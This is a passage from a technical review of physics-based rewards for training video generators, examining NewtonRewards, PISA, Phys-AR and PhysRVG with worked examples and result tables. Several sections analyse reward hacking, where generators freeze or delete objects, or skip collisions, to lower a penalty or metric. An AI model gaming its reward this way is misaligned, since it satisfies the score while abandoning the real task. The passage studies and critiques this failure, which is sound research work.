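which is highest at $p = 1$. The model earns the most by always generating contact, although 40% of the correct outcomes have none. This is a different failure from motion avoidance, because the object still falls, but it too raises the reward by leaving out part of what real scenes do. Li, Jia and Chen's remedy, SibPO, also compares each clip with the others generated from the same picture and lowers the reward for outcomes the model already produces often. On the same Cosmos generator it kept 86% of the correct spread, with a trajectory error of 0.089, similar to that of PISA's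 rewards.

### A simulated twin for every scene

PISA's rewards need a reference clip that starts from the same picture as the generated clip. Li, Michel and colleagues render the starting picture in a simulator, which also produces the correct continuation. ORO can therefore train only on scenes that someone can build, with 3D models, lighting and physical properties for everything that moves. Text prompts and ordinary photographs don't come with a matching simulation. A box falling on a floor is easy to simulate, but smoke, cloth or a gymnast would take far more work.

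The model trained on simulations is also less accurate on real footage. With the flow reward, its trajectory error was 0.022 on unfamiliar simulated objects and 0.067 on the real clips, about three times as large. PISA tested its rewards only on falls, and the later NewtonRewards study retested them on other motions, such as throws and slides.

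## NewtonRewards: rewarding constant acceleration

*What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NewtonRewards, which penalises a generator when the acceleration in its video changes from one frame to the next. The method is based on a law of motion, unlike PISA's rewards, which compare a generated fall with a simulated one. Li and colleagues' survey of post-training classes NewtonRewards among verifiable rewards, a term from language-model training for scores computed by a fixed rule, such as checking the answer to a sum. The rule in NewtonRewards is exact, but the velocities it uses are a neural network's estimates.

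### From Newton's second law to a penalty

By Newton's second law, an object's acceleration is the net force on it divided by its mass. If the force stays the same, so does the acceleration. This holds for a ball in the air, ignoring air resistance, and for a block sliding down a ramp, where gravity and friction are both constant. The velocity then changes by the same amount in every frame interval $\Delta t$:

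$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a\,\Delta t, \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t .$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the acceleration $a$:

$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0 .$$

A video does not contain velocities, so Le and colleagues estimate them from optical flow. Let $\phi_t$ be the flow that the RAFT network estimates between frame $t$ and the next one. Velocity is roughly $\phi_t/\Delta t$, and the constant $\Delta t$ drops out, which leaves the kinematic penalty:

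$$R_{\mathrm{kin}} = \big\|\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\big\|^2 .$$

The formula needs no value for gravity and no scale, which is convenient because 9.81 m/s² can correspond to any number of pixels, depending on the lens and the distance to the object. However, every constant acceleration gets a perfect score, including wrong values and zero. The table shows this for some simple cases, with downward flow counted as positive.

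| Motion | Flow in three successive intervals (pixels) | Second difference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fall | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall at half the correct gravity | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No motion | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct bounce | 6, 8, −5 | −15 | 225 |
| Fall straight through the floor | 6, 8, 10 | 0 | 0 |

The half-gravity case matters in practice because Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that generated balls often fall too slowly. The kinematic penalty cannot detect that error if the acceleration is steady.

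The bounce is physically correct, but it scores badly because the floor pushes on the ball for only a moment, so the net force is not constant. It is also penalized twice, since the next flows, 8, −5, −3, add another 225, for a total of 450. A ball that stops abruptly on the floor, with flows of 6, 8, 0, 0, gets a penalty of only 100 + 64 = 164.

Impacts are probably common in the training clips. Each clip lasts two seconds (32 frames), and a fall from the heights used in training takes 0.32 to 0.55 seconds, or five to nine frames. For the rest of the clip, the object must be landing, settling or lying still, unless it has left the picture. Le and colleagues do not describe excluding the frames around an impact. *PhysRVG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a reward based on an object's path, which led the generator to favour simple straight motion and avoid collisions.

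### The object moves but the pixels do not

The numbers above track the object as it moves, but the NewtonRewards penalty compares whole flow fields, subtracting values at the same pixel in successive frames. Le and colleagues compute it over the entire frame, reasoning that all flow belongs to the object because the camera and background are still. They do not discuss what happens when the object leaves one pixel and enters another. The following check is not in their paper.

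Suppose a box 20 pixels tall falls by 2, 4 and then 6 pixels. It is in rows 0 to 19 at the first measurement, rows 2 to 21 at the second and rows 6 to 25 at the third. In rows 6 to 19 the box is present all three times, and the second difference is zero, as intended. In rows 2 to 5 the box has left by the third measurement, so the second difference is 0 − 8 + 2 = −6, which adds 36 per row when squared. In rows 22 to 25 the box is present only at the third measurement, so the second difference is 6, which also adds 36 per row. Rows 0, 1, 20 and 21 add 4 each. A correct fall therefore receives a penalty of 304 in one column of pixels.

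| Motion of the box | Flow in three successive intervals (pixels) | Penalty down one column of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fall | 2, 4, 6 | 304 |
| Fall at half the correct gravity | 1, 2, 3 | 38 |
| No motion | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Steady speed | 4, 4, 4 | 256 |
| Correct bounce | 6, 8, −5 | 5,212 |
| Fall straight through the floor | 6, 8, 10 | 2,032 |

The penalty for the half-gravity fall is now exactly an eighth of the penalty for the correct one. As long as the box still overlaps its earlier positions, the penalty grows with the cube of its speed. At a steady speed of $v$ pixels per frame, it is $4v^3$ per column. Flow networks blur the edges of moving objects, so the actual penalties will differ, but slower motion will still have a smaller penalty.

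The penalty therefore favors less motion. Because it compares frames pixel by pixel, a frozen object gets a lower penalty than a correct fall, and the gradient pushes the generator to slow down even a fall that is already correct. A version that followed points on the object would avoid this, but it would still give a frozen object a penalty of zero, the same as a correct fall.

### The "mass" term

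Le and colleagues add a term that makes it costly to remove or alter the object. V-JEPA 2, a network that turns video into lists of numbers describing its content, processes both the generated clip and a simulated video of the same scene. If $z_t$ is the resulting description of frame $t$, the term is

$$R_{\mathrm{mass}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\|z_t^{\mathrm{gen}} - z_t^{\mathrm{sim}}\big\|^2 ,$$

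where $T$ is the number of frames. The full loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{phys}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{kin}} R_{\mathrm{kin}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{mass}} R_{\mathrm{mass}} .$$

RAFT and V-JEPA 2 stay frozen, but both are differentiable, so the generator is trained by backpropagating the reward through them. The paper does not give the two reward weights, although their balance probably determines how much reward the generator gains by slowing motion down.

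Le and colleagues call this term mass conservation. They argue that heavier objects change their motion more slowly under a given force, and that an object's appearance often reveals its material and hence its mass. But mass doesn't affect any of the five motions they study, because gravity and sliding friction are both proportional to it. A free-falling object accelerates at $g$, and one sliding down a ramp of angle $\theta$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ accelerates at $g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$, regardless of mass. Appearance also doesn't always reveal mass, since a hollow ball and a solid one can look the same.

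*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason to doubt how much mechanics such networks represent. It tested 56 vision-language models on annotated scenes of moving and colliding objects, and they did reasonably well on common-sense questions but struggled with Newtonian physics. It also probed ten vision foundation models, the broader class to which V-JEPA 2 belongs, and found gaps in them too.

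The mass term is more accurately described as a reference-based check on appearance. If the object vanishes, the generated frame no longer resembles the simulated one, and the loss rises. The full method therefore has the same practical limit as PISA, because every training scene needs a simulated counterpart, although the kinematic penalty alone does not require one.

### NewtonBench-60K and the training

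Le and colleagues simulated a dataset of 60,000 clips, NewtonBench-60K, to train and test the method. It has 10,000 training clips and 2,000 test clips for each of five motions. Le has published the dataset on Hugging Face.

| Motion | Conditions in training |
|---|---|
| Free fall | From rest, at heights of 0.5 to 1.5 m |
| Horizontal throw | 2 to 6 m/s |
| Parabolic throw | 2 to 6 m/s, at 15° to 75° |
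| Slide down a ramp | From rest near the top, ramp at 15° to 45° |
| Slide up a ramp | Launched uphill at 3 to 4 m/s, on the same kind of ramp |

The clips come from Kubric, as PISA's did, and have the same length and frame rate. A fixed camera films each motion from the side, so the object stays at roughly the same distance and its acceleration in the image is nearly constant. Test clips use objects and backgrounds absent from training. Half of them also go beyond the training conditions, with throws from greater heights, launch angles up to 90°, ramps as steep as 60° and friction changed by as much as 25%.

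One of the five motions, sliding up a ramp, does not quite fit the rule. Le and colleagues give the size of the acceleration as $g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$, the same as on the way down. But on the way up, friction acts in the same direction as gravity's pull down the slope, so the correct value is $g(\sin\theta + \mu\cos\theta)$. On a 30° ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.06, the object slows at 5.4 m/s² going up and speeds up at 4.4 m/s² coming back. Launched at 3 to 4 m/s, it turns round after 0.55 to 0.74 seconds, well within the clip if the ramp is long enough. The error in the formula does not affect the penalty, which contains no value for the acceleration. But a correct clip can include a change in acceleration when the object turns round, and the penalty discourages this change, though it is much smaller than the change in a bounce.

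Le and colleagues used Open-Sora 1.2, the same generator as PISA. They first fine-tuned it on the 50,000 training clips to continue a video from its first four frames. PISA's single starting frame would not work for a throw, because it does not show the object's speed. Four frames give three displacements, which is enough in principle to work out both speed and acceleration. They then trained the fine-tuned model with the reward, at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate.

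### Gains over fine-tuning, and PISA's rewards retested

Le and colleagues also trained the same fine-tuned model with each of PISA's three rewards, under the same settings. They scored every model on PISA's three measures and added two of their own. Velocity error compares the frame-to-frame movement of the object's centre with that in the simulated clip. Acceleration error does the same for the change in that movement. If $c_t$ is the object's centre in frame $t$, its acceleration is

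$$a_t = \frac{c_{t+2} - 2c_{t+1} + c_t}{\Delta t^2},$$

and the error is the root mean square difference from the simulated value. The table shows the results on the half of the test set that matches the training conditions. Lower is better for everything except overlap.

| Training | Trajectory error | Chamfer distance | Overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
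| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.1098 | 0.3159 | 0.1103 | 0.2792 | 3.324 | – |
| + PISA mask reward | 0.1099 | 0.3177 | 0.1138 | 0.2796 | 3.294 | 0.7% |
| + PISA flow reward | 0.1042 | 0.2963 | 0.1179 | 0.2799 | 2.722 | 7.2% |
| + PISA depth reward | 0.1079 | 0.3114 | 0.1146 | 0.2875 | 3.465 | 0.0% |
| + NewtonRewards | 0.0962 | 0.2930 | 0.1266 | 0.2628 | 3.043 | 9.75% |
| + kinematic penalty only | 0.1055 | 0.2993 | 0.1165 | 0.2737 | 2.535 | 8.1% |
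| + mass term only | 0.1109 | 0.3199 | 0.1145 | 0.2793 | 3.332 | 0.3% |

The average gain is the mean percentage improvement over the five measures. It differs from the published figure for two of PISA's rewards. Le and colleagues report 7.61% for the flow reward and 0.37% for the depth reward, but the five percentages in their table average 7.2% for flow and just below zero for depth.

NewtonRewards is the only method that improved all five measures while keeping objects in view in the examples Le and colleagues show. Its clearest success is in position, where trajectory error fell by 12.4%, compared with 3.9% for the kinematic penalty alone and a slight rise for the mass term alone. The two terms evidently work much better together. The mass-only result also makes it unlikely that the gain came simply from more training on simulated scenes.

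In the retest, PISA's flow reward cut acceleration error by 18%, more than twice the 8.5% cut from NewtonRewards, and came within three points of NewtonRewards on the overall average. This is a better result than Le and colleagues suggest when they conclude that matching visual features improves appearance and position but fails to enforce the laws of motion. The mask and depth rewards had almost no effect, although the depth reward had been as good as the flow reward in PISA's own tests on real falls.

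The gains also vary by motion. The next table gives the average change over the five measures for each one.

| Motion | PISA mask reward | PISA flow reward | PISA depth reward | NewtonRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | +5.4% | +8.9% | +5.2% | +10.6% |
| Horizontal throw | +0.8% | +3.8% | +1.6% | +4.8% |
| Parabolic throw | +1.4% | +9.9% | −0.9% | +12.7% |
| Slide down a ramp | −2.1% | −1.2% | −1.6% | +5.6% |
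| Slide up a ramp | +1.5% | +9.0% | −1.5% | +11.7% |

All three of PISA's rewards improved free fall, the motion Li, Michel and colleagues designed them for, but made sliding down a ramp slightly worse. Le and colleagues describe the flow reward as highly unstable, with a strong decline on the downhill ramp, but its decline there is the smallest of the three. NewtonRewards has its widest lead on sliding down a ramp. In the example clips, the fine-tuned model's cube tilts, slips or briefly floats above the ramp. PISA's rewards do not fix these faults, while NewtonRewards keeps the cube on the surface.

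Le and colleagues do not report how much these results vary across repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. They also report no human ratings and no general test such as VBench, so it is unclear whether the generator still handles ordinary prompts as well as before.

### Objects that slow down or vanish

When Le and colleagues removed the mass term, objects disappeared in their example clips. They describe the outcome as reward hacking, in which the model lowers the kinematic penalty by driving velocities towards zero instead of making the motion more correct. To measure this, they compared the average size of the optical flow in each model's videos and the average second differences, which they call residuals.

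| Training | Horizontal residual | Vertical residual | Average velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.00051 | 0.00114 | 0.102 |
| Kinematic penalty only | 0.00099 | 0.00033 | 0.034 |
| NewtonRewards | 0.00019 | 0.00051 | 0.071 |

With the kinematic penalty alone, average velocity fell by 67% and the vertical residual by 71%. Slower motion automatically produces smaller residuals, so the smaller residual is not evidence that the vertical motion became more regular.

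This result is unsurprising given how the penalty is calculated. Suppose the four given frames show an object falling by 2, 4 and 6 pixels. If the generator freezes or deletes the object immediately, the flows become 2, 4, 6, 0, 0, and the penalty along the object's path is 64 + 36 = 100. If the object instead falls for one more frame and then bounces correctly, the penalty rises to 450. The pixel-by-pixel comparison adds a further bias towards slow motion.

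The collapse was not total, though. The horizontal residual nearly doubled, which does not fit the account that Le and colleagues give, because a model that had frozen everything would have almost no residual in either direction. With both directions added together, the model trained only to reduce the residual ended with almost twice as much as the full method. Vanishing objects may be part of the reason, because when an object disappears in mid-flight, its flow drops from a high value to zero in a single frame.

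The mass term reduced the problem, but average velocity still fell by 30% under the full method. Le and colleagues describe this as maintaining non-trivial velocity, and they credit the smaller residuals to better dynamics. Some of the lost motion was probably jitter or drift, since the objects' positions and velocities both moved closer to the simulation. But unsquared residuals computed at fixed pixels grow with roughly the square of the speed, so a 30% slowdown would by itself cut them by about half. The actual reductions were 62% horizontally and 55% vertically, so more regular motion would explain only a small part of them. The paper does not report the average velocity of the simulated clips, which would show whether objects moved too much in the fine-tuned model's clips or too little in the final model's.

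### What the acceleration error rewards

The model with the vanishing objects has the lowest acceleration error in the comparison. It improved on fine-tuning by 23.75%, against 8.46% for the full method. Le and colleagues introduced this measure to test physical plausibility, but the model that scores best on it is the one they identify as reward hacking.

This is partly because acceleration error is very sensitive to shaking. Suppose the correct object speeds up by 2 pixels per frame in every frame. One generated object follows the correct path but shakes by one pixel, up in one frame and down in the next, while another never moves.

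| Generated object | Position error after 10 frames | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path with a one-pixel shake | 1 pixel | 4 pixels per frame² |
| No motion | 100 pixels | 2 pixels per frame² |

The frozen object has half the acceleration error of the object that stays within one pixel of the correct path. Each acceleration is calculated from three positions, so an alternating error of one pixel becomes an error of four, while the frozen object's error is only the missing acceleration. A reward that smooths or suppresses motion can therefore lower acceleration error without making a fall more correct. Velocity error is harder to lower this way, because the frozen object's error grows as the real object speeds up. Velocity error improved by only 2% in the model without the mass term.

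PISA's flow reward has the next best acceleration error, and it is the only other method for which Le and colleagues show objects disappearing, in clips of a parabolic throw and of a slide up a ramp. Its low error may therefore be partly an artefact, which would weaken the case for ranking it close to NewtonRewards.

Another possible cause is how Le and colleagues score frames in which the object is missing, which they do not explain. If they exclude those frames, a model can improve its average by deleting objects when their motion would be most wrong. This might also explain why trajectory error and overlap improved by 4% to 6% in the model without the mass term, even though one would expect slow or missing objects to make both worse.

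Averaging the five measures hides the failure. The reward-hacked model gained 8.1% on that average and ranks second in the table, above all of PISA's rewards. The problem showed up in the example videos and the average velocity.

### Unfamiliar conditions and real falls

On the test clips outside the training conditions, NewtonRewards again did better than fine-tuning on every measure.

| Measure | Fine-tuning, unfamiliar conditions | NewtonRewards, unfamiliar conditions | Gain | Gain in familiar conditions |
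|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error | 0.1297 | 0.1206 | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Chamfer distance | 0.4082 | 0.3780 | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Overlap | 0.0998 | 0.1025 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| Velocity error | 0.4230 | 0.3816 | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Acceleration error | 6.145 | 5.156 | 16.1% | 8.5% |

Outside the training range, the average gain of 8.6% is close to the 9.75% in familiar conditions, but the advantage shrank for position and overlap and grew for velocity and acceleration. A model that had learned the law of motion should also place the object better at new heights and speeds. The results look more like smoother motion along paths that are still wrong, since smoother motion also lowers the acceleration error. NewtonRewards' trajectory error was 25% higher than in familiar conditions, and PISA's fine-tuned model also lost accuracy outside its training range. Le and colleagues did not run PISA's rewards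 on these clips.

The gains almost disappeared on real footage. Le and colleagues tested the same models on the 361 real falls from PISA.

| Training | Trajectory error | Overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.1716 | 0.0198 | 2.449 | 18.42 |
| + PISA mask reward | 0.1712 | 0.0210 | 2.427 | 18.23 |
| + PISA flow reward | 0.1699 | 0.0182 | 2.424 | 18.33 |
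| + PISA depth reward | 0.1704 | 0.0218 | 2.440 | 18.35 |
| + NewtonRewards | 0.1698 | 0.0235 | 2.389 | 18.17 |

NewtonRewards has the best figure in every column, but trajectory error fell by only 1%, velocity error by 2.4% and acceleration error by 1.4%. Le and colleagues report an average gain of 4.15% and call this strong transfer from simulation to natural motion. Most of that average comes from overlap, which rose 18.7%, from 0.020 to 0.024 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

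All five models also did far worse on these clips than PISA's models had. Li, Michel and colleagues had fine-tuned the same generator, Open-Sora, and reduced its trajectory error on the real falls to 0.076. The fine-tuned model that Le and colleagues started from had about the same trajectory error as Open-Sora had in PISA's tests before any training on falls, and a lower overlap. The two teams may have prepared or scored the clips differently. Their training data also differed. Li, Michel and colleagues trained only on falls and set the camera's height and distance to match their real footage, while NewtonBench-60K divides its clips among five motions. Because the baseline is so weak on real footage, the last table is a poor test of any of the rewards.

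## PhysRVG and Phys-AR: reinforcement learning on object trajectories

The kinematic penalty in NewtonRewards gives a frozen ball a perfect score. Phys-AR and PhysRVG avoid this by comparing an object's path with a known one and using the comparison as the reward for GRPO. Phys-AR applies this reward to simulated balls in a two-dimensional world, and PhysRVG applies it to footage of rolling, falling, swinging and colliding objects.

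### Phys-AR: frames as short strings of tokens

For Phys-AR, Lin, Jia and colleagues trained a language model to continue a video (*Reasoning Physical Video Generation with Diffusion Timestep Tokens via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) calls Phys-AR a pioneering effort in using reinforcement learning for physical realism.

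A language model works with tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so each frame must first be converted into tokens. Most image tokenizers assign a token to each patch of the image. Phys-AR's tokenizer instead describes the whole 128×128-pixel frame with 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 256. During training, a decoder rebuilds the frame from a noisy copy. It receives only the first few tokens when there is little noise, more as the noise increases, and all 16 when the copy is pure noise. Each added token therefore has to supply the information erased by the added noise.

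Swapping patch tokens between two frames puts a piece of one picture into the other, while swapping Phys-AR's tokens changes a property such as the ball's size or position.

Lin and colleagues added the 256 tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1-8B and trained the model to predict the next token in simulated videos. The model receives three frames and generates the next 29 as 464 tokens. A language model draws each token from explicit probabilities, so GRPO can use these probabilities directly and doesn't need the stochastic sampler that flow models require.

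The reward has two parts. One compares each ball's velocity $v$ in the generated video with the simulator's value $\hat v$, and the other compares its radius:

$$R = \alpha\,e^{-k\,v_{\mathrm{error}}} + (1 - r_{\mathrm{error}}), \qquad v_{\mathrm{error}} = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\big|v_t^i - \hat v_t^i\big| .$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of valid frames, $\alpha$ is the maximum velocity reward and $k$ sets how fast the reward falls as the error grows. The second part checks that the ball stays the right size. Lin and colleagues call it a mass reward because the mass of balls of equal density depends only on their radius.

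A motionless ball loses almost all of the velocity reward but can keep all of the size reward. For example, with invented settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 2$, a ball that has the right size and should move at speed 4 gets a reward of 0.82 + 1 = 1.82 if its velocity error is 0.1, and almost exactly 1 if it never moves. The velocity reward is also nearly flat for large errors, so when every clip in a group has badly wrong speeds, differences in size may decide the ranking.

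### Speeds and sizes outside the training range

The test videos show uniform motion, parabolic flight and collisions. They come from PhyWorld, the mechanics simulations that Kang and colleagues used to show that video models copy their training examples. Lin and colleagues used different ranges of speed and size for each stage.

| Stage | Ball radius | Initial speed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.8–1.4 | 1.5–3.5 |
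| Reinforcement learning | 0.7–0.8 and 1.4–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 and 3.5–4.0 |
| Test outside the training range | 0.3–0.6 and 1.5–2.0 | 0–0.8 and 4.5–6.0 |

The next table gives the velocity error on the test outside the training range. The diffusion transformers are conventional generators trained for comparison.

| Model | Uniform motion | Parabola | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer, smallest | 0.288 | 0.311 | 0.153 |
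| Diffusion transformer, largest | 0.427 | 0.337 | 0.161 |
| Patch tokens, before reinforcement learning | 0.884 | 0.951 | 0.322 |
| Patch tokens, after | 0.281 | 0.426 | 0.120 |
| Phys-AR tokens, before reinforcement learning | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.184 |
| Phys-AR tokens, after | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.051 |

Before reinforcement learning, Phys-AR did worse than both diffusion transformers on all three motions, so the new tokens alone did not help it handle unfamiliar speeds. Reinforcement learning then cut its error by 93% on uniform motion, 91% on parabolas and 72% on collisions. The patch-token model, trained with the same reward, improved by 55% to 68%. The size of the language model also mattered. With Qwen-1.5B in place of Llama, the errors were 0.271, 0.399 and 0.185, no better overall than those of the smallest diffusion transformer.

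The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the reinforcement learning stage also introduced new speeds and sizes. The fast test balls start at speeds between 4.5 and 6.0, while speeds in the supervised stage went up to 3.5 and those in the reinforcement learning stage went up to 4.0. The comparison includes no model trained on the extra videos as ordinary supervised examples, and the diffusion transformers were not trained on them either. The results show that Phys-AR can extrapolate some way beyond its data, but they give weaker support to the claim by Lin and colleagues that reinforcement learning led the model to derive physical laws.

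There was less room for improvement within the familiar range. The error on parabolas fell from 0.024 to 0.018, below the 0.021 measured the same way on the simulator's own videos. Differences this small are within the measurement error.

In Phys-AR, the reward also counteracts a bias towards easy motion. Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to generate motion that was too slow, and it made large balls too small. The velocity reward directly penalises motion that is too slow, and the errors after training are small enough that little of it can remain.

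### PhysRVG: an object reduced to its centre

No simulator supplies the correct velocities for real footage, so *PhysRVG*, by Qiyuan Zhang, Biao Gong and colleagues, takes the correct path from the footage. The generator continues a real clip from its first five frames, and the reward compares the continuation with the rest of the real clip.

Someone first marks the moving object by hand in the opening frame. SAM 2, the network PISA also used, then follows the object and produces a mask for every frame. The centre of the mask becomes the object's position, $p_t$. The trajectory offset is the average distance between the generated and real positions over the $N$ frames compared:

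$$O = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big\|p_t^{\mathrm{gen}} - p_t^{\mathrm{real}}\big\| .$$

Unlike PISA's mask reward, the offset still guides training when the generated and correct masks don't overlap, because a ball 100 pixels from the right place scores better than one 200 pixels away.

Because a plain path reward led the generator to avoid collisions, Zhang and colleagues find the collisions and give them more weight. Their detector computes the object's acceleration from three successive positions:

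$$a_t = p_t - 2p_{t-1} + p_{t-2} .$$

A standard peak-finding program picks out the frames where acceleration jumps. Steady gravity produces no peak, while a bounce or a knock produces a sharp one. NewtonRewards penalises such a jump, whereas PhysRVG uses it to locate the frames that matter most. The weighted offset and the reward are

$$o_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t w_t\,\big\|p_t^{\mathrm{gen}} - p_t^{\mathrm{real}}\big\|, \qquad r = -\,o_c ,$$

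where $w_t$ is 3 at a collision, 2 in adjacent frames and 1 everywhere else.

### Two balls and a missed collision

Suppose ball A rolls to the right at 10 pixels per frame and hits ball B, which has the same mass and is at rest. A reaches B in frame 8 of 10 and stops, and B rolls away. A's correct positions are 10, 20 and so on up to 80 in frame 8, then 80 in frames 9 and 10. A's acceleration is zero until frame 9, where it is 80 − 160 + 70 = −10. Frame 9 therefore gets weight 3, and frames 8 and 10 get weight 2 if "adjacent" means one frame on either side.

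| Ball A in the generated clip | Plain offset | Weighted offset |
|---|---|---|
| Right path, but 4 pixels too low throughout | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Rolls straight through ball B | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Never moves | 52.0 | 84.0 |

Without weights, the clip with the missed collision scores better than the clip with the slight drift, because ball A is in the right place for eight frames and off by only 10 and 20 pixels in the last two. Adding the weights reverses the order. Ball B would add the same errors again in the missed-collision clip, because it stays put when it should roll away.

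The weights have less effect when the collision comes early. If A reaches B in frame 5, the ball that rolls through has five frames to move away from the correct path. Its unweighted offset is 15.0, against 4.0 for the drift. Weighting raises these to 19.0 and 5.6, so the missed collision is penalized slightly less relative to the drift than before. This is because the extra weight falls on the frames just after contact, when the two paths have barely separated.

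The example also assumes that the weights come from the real path. The published pseudocode runs the collision detector once for each generated clip and doesn't specify which path the detector examines. If it examined the generated path, the ball that rolls through B would have no acceleration peak, all its frames would have weight 1, and its offset would stay at 3.0. The drifting ball, which does stop, would have an offset of 5.6, so the reward would favour skipping the collision.

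A motionless ball scores badly in either case if it should be moving. Standing still can score better than moving only when the outcome is hard to predict. In the extreme case, suppose a struck ball should end up $d$ pixels from the point of contact but could leave in any direction. If the generator leaves it at the point of contact, the error is always $d$. If the generator sends it the right distance in a random direction, the average error is $4d/\pi$, or about 1.27$d$. The five opening frames usually narrow down the direction a great deal, so the incentive to stand still should be much weaker in practice. It would be strongest in glancing collisions and pile-ups, where a tiny difference at contact greatly changes the later motion.

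### The Mimicry-Discovery Cycle

If all the clips in a GRPO group are far from the real path, the best one may be only accidentally better. Zhang and colleagues add imitation in these cases, in a procedure they call the Mimicry-Discovery Cycle. For each training scene:

1. The generator makes 20 continuations, all from the same starting noise.
2. The reward program computes each continuation's weighted offset and the group's average, $\bar O_c$.
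3. GRPO computes its usual loss, $L_D$, from the rewards. This is the discovery part.
4. If $\bar O_c$ is above a threshold of 8, the program also computes the ordinary flow-matching loss, $L_M$. This is the mimicry part.

The total loss is

$$L = L_D + \begin{cases} L_M & \bar O_c > 8,\\ 0 & \bar O_c \le 8. \end{cases}$$

The model explores throughout training and also imitates on scenes where its attempts are poor, so it does not alternate between the two as the name suggests. The finished model's average offset on the benchmark is 15, and the weighted offset can only be larger, so imitation probably stays on for the harder scenes until the end of training.

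Without mimicry, the reward was unstable for the first 50 steps and settled at a lower level, and the final offset was 17.25, compared with 15.03 with mimicry. With a threshold of 4, which keeps mimicry on for more scenes, the reward rose steadily at first but stalled early, and the offset was 22.39, worse than without mimicry. With a threshold of 12, training behaved almost like GRPO alone and ended at 16.97. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result at 4 to the pixel-level loss, which they say limits the model's exploration.

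For exploration, only two of the 16 denoising steps in each training clip are random. Placing those two in the noisiest quarter of the process gave the best result, while making all 16 random raised the offset to 27.24 for the same computing time. The early placement makes sense for a reward on object paths, because the early, noisy steps fix the layout and movement. Training every weight of the generator with GRPO made the reward collapse early, so this stage trains only LoRA-style add-on weights.

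### How much came from the reward

*PhysRVG* starts from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, which generates video from text or a single picture. Supervised fine-tuning for 16,000 steps on about 10 million clips taught it to continue a video from five frames. The cycle then ran for 250 steps on rigid-body clips. Zhang and colleagues annotated about 700 of these by hand and set about 50 aside as a benchmark, PhysRVGBench. The clips come from the internet, the team's own experiments, video games and existing datasets, including PISA. In the video game clips, the path treated as correct is the one the game engine calculated. Every clip has the same prompt, which describes the video only as rigid-body motion.

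The benchmark uses the trajectory offset and the overlap (IoU) between generated and real masks.

| Training of Wan2.2-5B | Overlap | Trajectory offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 162.78 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.38 | 46.27 |
| + GRPO alone | 0.61 | 17.25 |
| + Mimicry-Discovery Cycle | 0.64 | 15.03 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 79% of the total drop in offset, GRPO for about 20%, and the mimicry part of the cycle for 1.5%. Fine-tuning and GRPO each raised overlap by 0.23. GRPO also removed 63% of the offset that fine-tuning had left, compared with 12% for PISA's best rewards.

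Neither share isolates the effect of its method. The fine-tuned model sees five frames, which show how fast the object is moving, while the original Wan model was built to start from at most one. Some of the gain from fine-tuning therefore probably comes from better input. The GRPO stage added the hand-picked rigid-body clips, and the comparison includes no model that received only supervised training on them. However, extending the earlier supervised training from 16,000 to 30,000 steps did not help, leaving the final offset at 15.08. Cutting it to 6,000 steps raised the offset to 37.23, so the reward could not make up for a poor starting point.

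The benchmark's offset is nearly the same quantity as the reward, so it is not a held-out evaluator. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have chosen the threshold, weights and noise settings by their scores on the same set of about 50 clips, which would make the final figures slightly optimistic. VideoPhy-2 provides better independent evidence because it played no part in the reward, and they report clear gains there too. On PhysRVGBench, the model beat every competitor on both measures, including generators that continue from video. In the competitors' clips, objects often took the wrong path or stayed still, even when they only had to roll in a straight line.

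There is little numerical evidence that the collision weights help. With equal weights for all frames, the offset was 15.41 and the overlap 0.64. The chosen weights reduced the offset to 15.03 and left the overlap unchanged, while increasing the collision weight from 3 to 5 worsened the offset to 16.17. The main evidence is a set of example clips in which GRPO without the weights gave smoother motion but wrong collisions, and the weighted version got the collisions right. An average offset is a poor test of collision accuracy, as the two-ball example shows. *IMPACT* (2026), a later study of rigid-body collisions, pairs each predicted impact with a reference impact at nearly the same time and computes an F1 score, which falls for both missed and invented impacts. A similar score for PhysRVG's clips would measure the effect of the weights much more directly.

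### What a centre path leaves out

A ball 20 cm across that rolls without slipping turns once every 63 cm, but a generated ball that slides the same distance without turning still earns a perfect reward, because its centre follows the same path. The generator may need help with rotation, because it seems to represent it poorly. Jain and Wu trained linear models to predict physical quantities from the internal features of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the generator that PhysRVG starts from. The linear models could recover an object's position and whether it was touching something, but they recovered orientation and spin only weakly.

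The path is also two-dimensional. A ball rolling straight towards the camera grows in the picture, but its centre hardly moves, so a large error in its speed barely changes the reward. Jain and Wu tested this kind of error by artificially shifting tracked objects. Their 3D measure rose equally for shifts across the view and along the line of sight, while the 2D measure did not detect the latter.

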